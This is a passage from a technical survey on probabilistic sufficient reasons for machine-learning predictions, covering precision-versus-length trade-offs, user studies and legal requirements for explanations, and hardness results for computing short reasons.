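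*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* reports precision for reasons of fixed size. Its first test used 50 random images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a model that classified digits as 3s or 5s by summing the outputs of six decision trees. The completions came from a statistical model fitted to the images, and each precision was estimated from 10,000 samples. The average precision was 0.99 for reasons of 10 pixels and rounded to 1.00 for reasons of 20 or 30 pixels.

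The 10 pixels should be compared with the at most 36 needed for an exact reason in this model, not with all 784 in the image. Each of the six trees tested at most six pixels for any given image, so fixing those pixels fixes the output of every tree, and with it the label. We can infer little from this comparison about the neural networks of Ignatiev and colleagues, whose exact reasons took up about 500 pixels.

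The choice of search method also mattered on these images. Anchors, run with a target of 0.95, returned reasons with an average precision of 0.66 under the fitted distribution, while the paper's own search reached 0.86 with the same number of pixels. Part of the gap arises because Anchors chose its reasons using a different distribution of completions. Even so, a user who drew the curve from the Anchors reasons would have greatly underestimated the reliability of short reasons.

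The second test used Adult, the census dataset, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers dropped three features, leaving eleven, which let them find minimum exact reasons by trying all subsets. These reasons had 4.30 features on average.

| Features in the reason | Average precision | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
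| 3 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

Reasons with two features thus have an average precision of 0.95 and are less than half as long as an exact reason. But many of them fall below that average, so a user who requires 0.95 for every person will need more than two features for some people. The first feature also contributes less than its precision of 0.88 suggests, because about three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, and a reason with no features would already do fairly well for most of them.

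Izza and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs*, fixed the threshold δ and measured the size of the reasons. They studied naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the separate evidence from each feature, much like a linear model. For up to 200 instances in each of ten datasets, they computed an exact reason, then removed features one at a time as long as the precision stayed at or above δ under the uniform distribution. They used target sizes of 9, 7 and 4, and didn't trim exact reasons that already met the target. The run with target 4 trimmed the most reasons, so it shows most of the possible reduction in size. Each cell below gives the average size and the average precision.

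| Dataset | Exact size | δ = 0.98 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.93 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chess | 12.1 | 5.7, 0.987 | 5.3, 0.979 | 4.8, 0.962 | 4.8, 0.959 |
| mushroom | 10.7 | 6.3, 0.987 | 5.0, 0.964 | 4.2, 0.945 | 3.6, 0.921 |
| adult | 6.8 | 4.8, 0.987 | 3.9, 0.969 | 3.4, 0.952 | 3.0, 0.935 |
| tumor | 5.3 | 4.1, 0.994 | 3.2, 0.960 | 3.1, 0.955 | 3.0, 0.953 |
| vote | 5.3 | 4.6, 0.996 | 4.1, 0.983 | 4.1, 0.981 | 4.0, 0.972 |
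| mamo | 4.9 | 4.6, 0.997 | 3.9, 0.978 | 3.9, 0.977 | 3.6, 0.962 |
| xd6 | 4.5 | 4.5, 1.000 | 4.5, 1.000 | 4.3, 0.983 | 4.3, 0.983 |
| threeOf9 | 4.2 | 4.2, 1.000 | 4.0, 0.992 | 3.9, 0.992 | 3.8, 0.983 |

The two remaining datasets gave nearly the same figures as chess and mushroom. Where exact reasons were long, the first few exceptions shortened them the most. On mushroom, lowering δ from 1 to 0.98 removed 2.2 features per percentage point, compared with about 0.4 per point from 0.98 to 0.95 and about 0.3 from 0.95 to 0.90. On chess, the reasons lost more than half their length by δ = 0.98, then less than one more feature between 0.98 and 0.90.

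The chess average also combines reasons that evidently shrank to almost nothing with others that stayed about as long as before. At δ = 0.98, the mean size was 5.7 features with a standard deviation of 5.0, and 46 percent of the reasons had four features or fewer.

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that 0.95 is a good threshold for short and precise reasons. Their figures support that for the mushroom and adult datasets. On chess, 0.98 would have given reasons of almost the same length with a smaller error, and on xd6 the 0.95 threshold did not shorten the reasons at all.

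Decision trees gave more mixed results. In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) trained trees up to 16 levels deep on seven datasets and computed minimum reasons for up to 500 instances per dataset, again under the uniform distribution.

| Dataset | Exact size | δ = 0.95: size, precision | δ = 0.90: size, precision | Length saved at 0.90 |
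|---|---|---|---|---|
| spambase | 7.4 | 3.7, 0.961 | 2.4, 0.924 | 68% |
| kr-vs-kp | 4.8 | 3.9, 0.981 | 3.2, 0.954 | 33% |
| adult | 6.8 | 6.2, 0.984 | 5.6, 0.946 | 18% |
| texture | 6.2 | 5.4, 0.993 | 5.4, 0.985 | 13% |
| dermatology | 4.4 | 4.1, 0.997 | 4.0, 0.988 | 9% |
| letter | 8.2 | 8.0, 0.996 | 7.7, 0.977 | 6% |
| soybean | 6.4 | 6.4, 0.998 | 6.1, 0.981 | 5% |

The contrast is sharper among instances whose exact reason had more than seven features. For these, the average length fell from 10.0 features to 5.1 and then 3.1 on spambase, but only from 8.9 to 8.7 and then 8.4 on letter.

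The number of labels may explain much of this. The first three datasets in the table have two labels each, and the other four have more, up to 26 in the letter dataset. When a free feature sends a completion down a different branch of the tree, the completion may still end at the original label by chance. This is quite likely with two labels and unlikely with 26, so leaving a feature out lowers precision more when there are many labels. Seven datasets are too few to settle this, since they also differ in other ways.

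The journal paper, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, repeats the tree figures and adds decision diagrams, which resemble trees whose branches can rejoin. On five of six datasets, lowering δ from 1 to 0.95 shortened the minimum reason by an average of at most 0.2 features.

These datasets have only six to nine features, and simple arithmetic limits what exceptions can save in such a small model. With binary features and the uniform distribution, a reason that leaves m features free has $2^m$ completions, so a single exception costs $2^{-m}$ of precision. An inexact reason can therefore meet δ only if

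$$m \ge \log_2 \frac{1}{1-\delta}.$$

A reason that allows exceptions must leave at least five features free to meet δ = 0.95, and at least four to meet δ = 0.90. The corral dataset has six binary features, so at δ = 0.95 such a reason could have named only one, and all 100 instances needed exact reasons of three features. At δ = 0.90 two features were enough, with one exception in 16 (a precision of 0.9375). A user who chose 0.95 without looking at the curve would have missed that lowering the threshold by a little over one percentage point shortens every reason by a third.

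### What the shape of a curve means for the user

If the curve rises steeply at first and then stays high, as it does for the thousand-feature model, a few features decide the output in nearly all completions. The user can give only those features as the reason. How far precision rises above that of the empty reason matters here as much as the final precision.

On a plateau, extra features lengthen the reason without making it noticeably more reliable, so the best choice is the shortest reason on it. A combination of features can raise the curve again after a flat stretch, so a few more sizes are worth computing before choosing. If the plateau sits near the starting level and lasts almost to the full list of features, as with parity, no short reason explains the prediction, even though lowering δ will produce a shorter one.

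A reason gets much longer as δ approaches 1 when removing the last small part of the error takes many features, as in the naive Bayes models for chess. Before accepting the error, the user should check whether the exceptions can occur in practice and whether they mostly affect one group.

When the size of a reason changes gradually over a wide range of δ, there is no natural stopping point, and the size depends heavily on the exact value of δ. Giving the sizes for two or three neighbouring thresholds shows this. In a small model where the size changes in a few large steps, it is better to check whether δ lies just above a step, as it did for corral.

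The curve for one instance is rarely enough to describe a model. Based on the chess results, it seems worth drawing curves for a few dozen instances, including some from each label and each important group, and checking the longest and least reliable reasons as well as the averages.

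## Setting the trade-off: who decides, and at what value

The trade-off curve shows the best precision available at each explanation size, but someone has to pick a point on it. A refused applicant, the lender's lawyers and an outside auditor may all want different points. One may be able to name an acceptable error, while another may only know how many features they are willing to read.

### Four ways to state the choice

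Let err(S) be the error of a reason S. A user who knows how much error is tolerable can set a *threshold* and ask for the shortest reason that meets it:

$$\min_S |S| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{prec}(S) \ge \delta.$$

Choosing the shortest reason whose precision is at least δ puts no limit on the reason's length. It can also return a reason that is less precise than another of the same length. In the five-feature model with δ = 0.6, {1, 3} and {1, 4} are both shortest reasons, but their precisions are 7/8 and 5/8 respectively. A program should therefore break ties in favour of the more precise reason.

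A user with limited space or patience can set a *length limit* instead:

$$\min_S \text{err}(S) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |S| \le k.$$

In *Approximating Probabilistic Explanations via Supermodular Minimization*, Bounia and Koriche use this form and search only the subsets of an exact reason they already have. This makes the search smaller, but if the instance has several exact reasons, the best short reason may not be a subset of the one they started from. A length limit also puts no bound on the error. For the parity function, every limit below the full number of features leaves an error of one half, so the program has to report the error along with the reason.

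A *weighted sum* puts both quantities on one scale. If each feature costs c to read and a misled reader costs L, the task is

$$\min_S \; c\,|S| + L\cdot\text{err}(S).$$

The last form is a *full list* of the options that no other option beats. A reason S is on the list if there is no S′ with

$$|S'| \le |S| \quad\text{and}\quad \text{err}(S') \le \text{err}(S),$$

where at least one of the two inequalities is strict. Such options are called Pareto-optimal, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. In the five-feature model the list has four entries, which are the four points of the curve. Where a curve falls as features are added, the list skips the sizes that are both longer and less precise than a smaller one.

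A method can combine weights with hard limits. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017) describes a method that imitates a whole model with a set of if-then rules. It maximises a weighted sum of five terms, including agreement with the model and brevity, subject to hard limits on the number of rules and the length of the longest one. Users can choose the weights themselves or have them tuned automatically on data, but they have to set the limits to suit the application.

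### A customer and a lender at the same bank

Even two people who name the same threshold may mean different things by it. Subercaseaux and colleagues imagine a bank customer who asks for an explanation with a precision of 0.95. She would hardly mind if it held for 94.9997 percent of applicants instead, especially if that made it shorter. But the bank would be misleading her, and could face legal trouble, if it gave her an explanation that fell short of the stated precision.

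Subercaseaux and colleagues cover both cases with one definition. A program takes δ and a tolerance ε, and returns a minimum reason for some threshold δ* between δ − ε and δ + ε. They need the tolerance because their algorithm for linear models estimates precision from samples and cannot always hit δ exactly. The program can serve either party by shifting the interval.

| | Range for δ* | Guaranteed precision | Length |
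|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | δ − ε to δ | at least δ − ε | no longer than the shortest reason for δ |
| Lender | δ to δ + ε | at least δ | possibly longer than the shortest reason for δ |

The lender's caution can lengthen an explanation even in a small model. Suppose the bank promises a precision of 7/8 and uses the five-feature model. The customer's version returns {1, 3}, which has a precision of exactly 7/8. The lender's version will almost always return {1, 3, 4}, because any threshold even slightly above 7/8 requires a third feature. Caution adds more features when each one raises precision only slightly. In the linear model with 10,001 features, each extra feature raised precision by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, so aiming one percentage point too high adds five to ten features.

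*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same distinction in radiation treatment planning. Doctors aim to cover more than 95 percent of a tumour, a target they can miss slightly, but they must keep the dose to the bladder below a fixed limit. The customer's δ is a target, while the lender's is a limit. Software with a single box for δ should make clear whether the value entered is treated as a target or a limit.

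Subercaseaux and colleagues assume that users care more about extra features than about tiny changes in δ. This is plausible for the customer, but they cite no user study to support it.

### What a weighted sum hides

To choose an explanation by weighted sum in the five-feature model, we assign a penalty of 1 to each feature. L is then the penalty for misleading a reader, measured in features. We assume the reader uses the reason to predict the output for one random completion, so the expected penalty for error is L times err(S). The option with the lowest total penalty in each column is in bold.

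| Size | Error | Total cost | L = 2 | L = 5 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75L | **1.50** | 3.75 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 + 0.5L | 2.00 | 3.50 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 2 + 0.125L | 2.25 | **2.63** | 3.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | **3.00** |

The reasons of size 0 and size 2 are tied when 0.75L = 2 + 0.125L, which gives L = 3.2. Those of size 2 and size 3 are tied when 0.125L = 1, which gives L = 8. So the empty reason is best when L is below 3.2, {1, 3} is best between 3.2 and 8, and the exact reason is best above 8.

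No value of L selects the one-feature reason {1}. Its weighted sum of size and error is lower than the empty reason's only when L is above 4, and at those values the sum for {1, 3} is lower still. On a plot of error against size, the straight line from the empty reason to {1, 3} passes through an error of 0.4375 at size 1, and {1} lies above that line with an error of 0.5. No choice of weights can select a point above such a line, so a user who moves a slider for L will see the reason jump from no features to two.

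If penalties really are proportional to length and error, skipping {1} is correct. But if the reason has to fit into a text message with room for one feature, a length limit of 1 selects {1}, and the full list also includes it. The result also changes if long reasons are disproportionately tiring. With reading penalties of 0, 1, 4 and 9 for the four sizes, {1} has the lowest total penalty for every L between 4 and 8.

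For the census dataset Adult, the average precisions reported earlier were 0.88, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99 for one to four features. With a penalty of 1 per feature, the second feature is worth adding when L is above about 14, the third when it is above about 33, and the fourth when it is above about 100. In the thousand-feature model, going from one feature to an exact reason adds 250 features and removes an error of less than 10⁻⁵⁴. That would be worthwhile only if misleading one reader were worse than making someone read 10⁵⁶ features.

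Weighted sums remain popular because they give users one simple control. Tadesse et al. (2025), in *Transparent Trade-Offs Between Properties of Explanations*, optimise explanations for a weighted sum of several properties and let users adjust the weights. When the explanations are sufficient reasons, designers can show the neighbouring points of the trade-off curve beside the control, so that users still see options like {1}.

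### Preferences about which features appear

People may prefer one reason to another of the same length and precision. For example, an applicant may prefer to hear about her savings, which she can change, rather than her age. *Pareto-Optimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Bounia, 2026) adds such preferences to the trade-off between size and error, with actionability, fairness and cost as examples.

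Bounia states the problem both as a weighted sum and as a search for Pareto-optimal options, and gives three algorithms. The first finds an approximate solution to the weighted version, with a guarantee on how far it can be from the best. The second lists the Pareto-optimal options for the user to explore interactively. The third is for users who rank their preferences strictly, so a lower-ranked preference never outweighs a higher-ranked one. Bounia also proves that the problem is NP-hard for decision trees, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021) had already presented several Pareto-optimal interpretations of black-box models in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*.

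A preference can leave more options to choose between. Suppose feature 3 of the five-feature model is the only one a person cannot change, and a user would rather not see it in the reason. The list of unbeaten options then grows from four to five.

| Reason | Size | Error | Names feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no features | 0 | 3/4 | no |
| {1} | 1 | 1/2 | no |
| {1, 4} | 2 | 3/8 | no |
| {1, 3} | 2 | 1/8 | yes |
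| {1, 3, 4} | 3 | 0 | yes |

The new entry is {1, 4}, which has three times the error of {1, 3} but includes only features the person can change. If avoiding feature 3 takes strict priority over precision, no reason can have a precision above 5/8, however many other features it includes. The user would then have to accept an error of at least 3/8, even though {1, 3} would reduce it to 1/8. The full list lets the user see this before deciding.

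A fairness preference that penalises reasons mentioning ethnicity may produce explanations that omit it even though the model uses it. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to favour reasons that mention ethnicity. Preferring features that people can change has a milder drawback: readers may take the listed features as advice on what to change, which a sufficient reason does not provide.

### How much readers can handle

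Two related studies measured how much extra length burdens readers. For *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people online, 100 for each of six experiments. Participants saw facts about an alien, a set of if-then rules and a recommendation, and had to judge whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The examples involved aliens so that participants couldn't use prior knowledge. Three experiments were about recipes and three about medicine.

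In the experiments on length, the rules took up 2, 6 or 10 lines. After excluding people who failed the practice questions, Narayanan and colleagues analysed 88 participants for recipes and 73 for medicine. Each extra line added 3.8 seconds to response time for recipes and 3.3 seconds for medicine, so going from 2 to 10 lines added about half a minute. Accuracy fell slightly with length, but after correction for the number of tests, the fall remained significant only for medicine.

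*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended the design to 900 recruits and three tasks. Participants predicted the system's recommendation from the rules, checked a given recommendation, or decided whether changing one fact would affect whether a recommendation was right. The length experiments kept 128 participants and used explanations of 2, 5 or 10 lines. An extra line now added only about one second, and no change in the explanations had a significant effect on accuracy. The task mattered more, as questions about a changed fact took 14 to 21 seconds longer than predictions and people answered them less accurately.

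Newly defined concepts also slowed people down more than length did. In the study by Lage and colleagues, each new concept added about six seconds. Both studies found that people were faster when a concept's conditions were written directly in the rule than when a separate line gave them a name. "Debt above half of income" may therefore be easier to use as a reason than the shorter "high leverage" with a definition elsewhere.

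Each line in these experiments is a separate rule, and readers can skip rules that do not apply, but someone using a sufficient reason has to check every feature in it. Those features are most comparable to the terms in a rule's output, which participants had to read in full. Each extra term added between 1.3 and 2.4 seconds across the two studies.

Reading another feature is a small burden compared with most mistakes. If a feature takes two seconds to read and a misled applicant wastes an hour, L is 1,800, far above the value of 100 at which the fourth feature in Adult was worth adding. Reading time alone would therefore justify quite long reasons. A better argument for brevity is that people may stop paying attention. Participants in the study by Narayanan and colleagues are poor evidence about that, because they had passed practice questions and were told to put accuracy first. The paper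 also cites an earlier study of house-price predictions in which longer explanations were harder to use accurately.

### Miller's "seven"

Papers on short reasons often justify a length limit by citing George Miller's 1956 article on the number seven. Bounia and Koriche describe Miller's claim as being that people can reason about only seven plus or minus two elements at once, and write that many experiments have confirmed this limit. Narayanan and colleagues describe it as a claim about how many items people can hold in working memory.

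The difference matters because readers can look at a written reason without having to memorise it. An item in Miller's sense can also be a group. The nine letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember one by one but easy to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. "Age 40, married, two children" might count as one item for a reader who pictures a family, and as three for a reader who doesn't.

The experiments on length tested explanations both shorter and longer than seven lines, and accuracy did not collapse at ten. Each experiment tested only three lengths, too few to locate a precise breaking point, and measured length in lines rather than features. The results do not support seven as a special number, though they do not rule out some other limit. A designer who wants a length limit would do better to test a few lengths on the intended readers than to cite Miller.

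### When a simpler explanation backfires

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) examines what happens when explanations leave out or simplify parts of the system. It calls an explanation *sound* to the extent that what it says about the system is true, and *complete* to the extent that it covers the whole system.

Kulesza and colleagues had 17 people listen to up to eight songs from a music recommender and gave them explanations on paper. The recommender used 100 decision trees to choose songs. Two of the four groups saw a sample of the actual trees, while the group with the least sound explanations saw a single rule, based on one feature, that approximated all 100. The researchers varied completeness by adding or removing information, such as an overview of the whole process. They scored each person's understanding on a scale from 0 to 10.

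The researchers had expected medium levels of soundness and completeness to work best. Instead, most people in that group scored near the bottom, and three of the four best scores came from the group with the most sound and most complete explanations. People who got sound but incomplete explanations scored among the lowest. Those with complete but unsound explanations did second best on average and found the effort most worthwhile, but they also gave the three lowest ratings of trust. One of them could not see why the system kept returning to loudness and ignored everything else.

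These results are suggestive at best because each group had only four or five people. Readers distrusted the one-feature rule, which is the closest thing in the study to a very short reason with unstated exceptions, and their distrust fits the case for stating the error. But the study does not show that longer sufficient reasons are better. The extra information that seemed to help most was about how the system worked, which a sufficient reason of any length does not include.

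More recent evidence suggests that how detail is presented matters as well as how much is given. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a 2026 user study, compared summaries with detailed explanations of a model's training data, each shown either all at once or step by step. People who received the details step by step took in much more content, yet reported about the same mental load as those who saw summaries. Details shown all at once did not consistently help people criticise the data better than summaries did. Participants found summaries the most comfortable, but comfort was a poor guide to whether they had enough information, so a reader's preferred length may be too short for the task.

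### What the law asks of a reason

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, already addresses both the length and the accuracy of lenders' explanations. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, a lender that refuses credit must disclose the principal reasons. The comment sets no number, but adds that more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

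The commentary is much stricter about accuracy. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and when a scoring system made the decision, the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The figure of four reasons is therefore advice, and does not excuse a lender from disclosing a further principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

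A principal reason differs from a sufficient reason. The commentary accepts one method that compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who just passed, and names the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose the five-feature model decides on loans and refuses an applicant with values (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), whose total score is −4. Three possible inputs have a total of exactly 5, the lowest passing score. Compared with their average, the applicant scores 5 points lower on feature 1, 2 points lower on feature 3 and two thirds of a point lower on each of the others.

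Feature 1 alone is an exact sufficient reason here, because nobody with a 0 on it can score above 3. A tool that returns the shortest exact reason would therefore name only feature 1. But feature 3 accounts for 2 of the 9 missing points and could well count as a principal reason that the lender has to disclose, so a precision of 1 does not guarantee that a notice complies with Regulation B. Bounia's framework allows a preference for leaving out awkward features, which could cause the same problem.

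The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) both list three main changes, which concern disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. None concerns the reasons lenders must give for a refusal, and the commentary still contains the remark about four reasons.

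In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in Case C-203/22 on a mobile phone operator that had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

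The judgment sets no maximum length or minimum precision, but it does rule out giving only a formula, which is perfectly accurate but not an adequate explanation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is closer to a contrastive reason than to a sufficient one. A lender could give both kinds of reason. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes pairing explanations so that one covers what the other leaves out.

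### Whether high stakes require exact reasons

Where a wrong decision can do serious harm, some researchers would accept only explanations that hold without exception. João Marques-Silva, who co-wrote the 2018 paper that measured exact reasons for small neural networks, has argued in joint work that explanations can justify trust only if they are logically rigorous. On this view, a reason that sometimes fails is a poor basis for trusting a medical or safety-critical model.

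There is a good case for δ = 1 in such settings. If a triage model processes a million patients who match a reason with precision 0.999, about a thousand of them get a different output from the one the reason predicts. Precision also counts all exceptions equally, whether they inconvenience a patient or kill one. And it depends on the reference distribution, which may be wrong or change, whereas an exact reason stays exact when the distribution changes. A fraudster who learns of an exception will use it every time, however rare it is in the reference distribution.

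The usual reply is that exact reasons are too long to help anyone. *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* (2026) uses this to motivate probabilistic explanations, even for decision trees and rule lists, which many people consider easy to understand. A doctor who receives 500 pixels as the reason for a diagnosis cannot check it, however rigorous the proof. Exactness also concerns only the model's behaviour, so an exact reason can be true of the model even when the model is wrong about a whole group of patients.

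Some of a reason's length comes from ruling out inputs that cannot occur. Excluding those inputs beforehand often allows a shorter reason that still holds for every remaining input. This keeps most of the protection, provided the list of impossible inputs is right.

Rigour does not require δ = 1 either. Marques-Silva and Yacine Izza recommended a threshold of 0.95 for the naive Bayes classifiers discussed earlier, and calculated the precision rather than estimating it from a few samples. A proof that a reason has precision of at least 0.95 is as rigorous as a proof that it has no exceptions, though it proves something weaker.

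In many cases, the difference in length between an exact reason and one that allows exceptions should settle the choice. For the decision trees trained on the letter dataset, for example, lowering δ to 0.95 saved only 0.2 features on average, so there was little to gain by accepting exceptions. When the difference is large, the choice should depend on how the reason will be used. A program that relies on a reason to block dangerous outputs can easily process 500 conditions and should get an exact reason. A patient needs a shorter one, and the hospital can keep the exact reason on file for an investigator.

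### Who should hold the control

The person harmed by a mistake is rarely the one who configures the software. How much risk of error to accept depends on what a wrong decision would do. Kwisthout's *Most Inforbable Explanations* compares a doctor, who needs a diagnosis specific enough to prescribe medication, with a project manager, who only needs to know roughly why a colleague is absent. In Kwisthout's setting a more specific explanation is less likely to be true, whereas adding features to a sufficient reason usually makes it more reliable, but in both cases the right choice depends on what the explanation is for. Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that users need different explanations depending on their goals, preferences and cognitive limits.

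It seems sensible to divide the decision between readers and the organisation that issues the reasons, or its regulator. Readers of a refusal letter seldom know what δ means, and the study of training-data explanations suggests that they may settle for too little detail. The lender knows its model better but has an interest in reasons that look tidy. The organisation or regulator would set a minimum precision, based on the harm a false expectation could do, and publish it. Readers would then choose how much detail they want above that minimum.

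Readers do not need to see every option. Chen and colleagues note that exploring all the Pareto-optimal solutions can overwhelm a decision-maker, and most curves have only a few points worth offering. For the five-feature model with a minimum of 0.8, the choice is between {1, 3} and {1, 3, 4}. A screen could show {1, 3} with its error rate of one in eight, and add feature 4 if the reader asks for a reason without exceptions.

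Revealing detail step by step works smoothly here because the longer reason contains the shorter one. The feature ranking that Subercaseaux and colleagues use for linear models always gives nested reasons under the uniform distribution. In other models, the best four-feature reason may share only one or two features with the best three-feature reason, so a reader who asks for more detail would see some of the earlier features disappear. The designer can either openly replace the reason or add features to the one already shown. Adding features keeps the explanation stable but may require more of them to reach the same precision.

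## Computing a short reason when the model's structure is known

Once someone has chosen a threshold or a length limit, a program has to find a reason that meets it. The program must decide which reasons to consider, which is a search problem, and compute the precision of each one, which is a counting problem. Counting is easy and search is hard for some models, while the reverse is true for others.

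### Counting and searching

Counting is easy in a decision tree because every input follows a single path from the root to a leaf, so a program can go through the leaves instead of the completions. If a path does not contradict the reason, $2^m$ completions follow it, where m is the number of features that neither the reason nor the path fixes. Bounia and Koriche give a tree over three binary features that returns 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 0 or if all three features are 1, and 0 otherwise. Two of its leaves have the label 1. The path to one tests only features 1 and 2, so two inputs follow it. The path to the other tests all three features, so one input follows it. The tree therefore returns 1 for three of the eight inputs, and the empty reason for the instance (1, 1, 1) has precision 3/8.

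For decision trees, the hard part is searching for the shortest reason. Subercaseaux and colleagues point out that even if we know it has exactly k features, there is no obvious way to find it except to try every set of k features. With 100 features and k = 7, there are 16 billion such sets.

By contrast, for a linear model under the uniform distribution, a simple ranking finds the features, but computing a reason's exact error is hard. Suppose the weights are positive whole numbers, the model returns 1 when the weights of the features equal to 1 add up to more than T, and every feature of the instance is 1. The error of the empty reason is then the share of all subsets of the features whose weights add up to at most T. Counting these subsets is the counting version of the knapsack problem, and a fast exact method for it would also solve every problem in the class NP quickly.

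A program can estimate the precision by sampling instead. If it draws N random completions, the share that keep the label lies within t of the true precision, except with a *failure probability* of at most γ, provided that

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2t^2}.$$

For an estimate within one percentage point and γ = 0.01, this takes about 26,500 completions, however many features the model has.

### Why removing features one at a time can fail

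A program can find a minimal exact reason in one pass of deletion, as it could for the confidence-aware reasons described earlier. It starts from the whole instance and tries to remove each feature once.

This fails when δ is below 1, because a longer reason can be less precise. In the five-feature model, adding feature 5 to {1} lowers the precision from 1/2 to 3/8, so {1} meets a threshold of 1/2 but {1, 5} does not.

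For the same reason, a feature that a program cannot remove at first may become removable later. Suppose δ = 7/8 and the program tries the features in the order 4, 2, 5, 1, 3.

| Feature tried | Remaining features | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | {1, 2, 3, 5} | 1/2 | keep 4 |
| 2 | {1, 3, 4, 5} | 1 | remove 2 |
| 5 | {1, 3, 4} | 1 | remove 5 |
| 1 | {3, 4} | 1/2 | keep 1 |
| 3 | {1, 4} | 5/8 | keep 3 |

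The program ends with {1, 3, 4}, although {1, 3} also meets the threshold. Feature 4 was needed only while features 2 and 5, which count against the label, were in the reason, so a second pass would remove it.

Repeated passes can fail too. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give a three-feature example that behaves like the earlier model whose label is 0 when exactly one feature is 0. For the instance (1, 1, 1), removing any one feature from the full list lowers the precision from 1 to 1/2. At δ = 5/8 the program therefore keeps all three features, however many passes it makes. The empty reason has precision 5/8, but the program could find it only by removing all three features at once.

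### What the hardness results rule out

Researchers have studied whether a better search could avoid these traps in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. Most of their answers depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP, under which no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem.

| Model | What no polynomial-time algorithm can do for every input | Assumption |
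|---|---|---|
| Neural network | find a minimum reason, or guarantee one close to minimum length | P ≠ NP |
| Decision tree | find a minimum reason, for any fixed δ above 0 | P ≠ NP |
| Decision tree | find a minimal reason, if the user may choose any δ | P ≠ NP |
| Decision tree | guarantee a reason close to minimum length, even with some tolerance on δ | no quasi-polynomial algorithm for SAT |
| Linear model | compute the exact size of the minimum reason | exact counting is not polynomial |

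For neural networks, Wäldchen and colleagues showed in 2021 that finding a minimum reason is among the hardest problems in a class called NP^PP, in which even checking a proposed answer requires solving a hard counting problem. They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a reason within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the minimum length, for any α > 0. This rules out nearly every useful guarantee, because simply listing all d features gives a reason at most d times as long as a nonempty minimum one.

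For trees, Arenas and colleagues prove the two results that assume only P ≠ NP. The second is more surprising, because a minimal exact reason for a tree is easy to find. They show it is NP-hard even to tell whether some smaller part of a reason is at least as precise as the whole. They leave open whether finding a minimal reason is still hard when δ is fixed in advance, say at 0.95. Bounia and Koriche prove that the version with a length limit remains hard even when the search is restricted to parts of a known exact reason.

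Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, extends the approximation result to trees. It is hard to distinguish trees that have a very short and very precise reason from trees in which even a moderately precise reason needs almost all the features. A program that reliably got close to the minimum length could distinguish them, so getting close is also hard.

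In October 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) discusses. The hypothesis said that solving 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The results that assume only P ≠ NP still hold, as does the result for linear models, which needs an even weaker assumption.

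Kozachinskiy's result needs the stronger assumption that SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm, meaning none that runs in time $2^{(\log n)^c}$ for a constant c. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied this, so its refutation removes that support for the assumption. The refutation alone does not overturn Kozachinskiy's result, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential without being quasi-polynomial. For a million variables, a running time of $2^{n/\log_2 n}$, which is faster than exponential, is about $2^{50{,}000}$, while the quasi-polynomial $2^{(\log_2 n)^2}$ is about $2^{400}$.

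These are all worst-case results. They rule out an algorithm that is fast for every tree, but the trees people train may be much easier.

### Removing features until none can go

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, settle for a weaker goal. A reason S is *locally minimal* if it meets the threshold and removing any single feature makes it fail:

$$\text{prec}(S) \ge \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \text{prec}(S \setminus \{i\}) < \delta \ \text{ for every } i \in S.$$

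The full list in the three-feature example is locally minimal at δ = 5/8 but not minimal. A program can find a locally minimal reason as follows.

1. Start with all the features, or with an exact reason if one is available.
2. Sort the features from least to most useful, using sampled completions.
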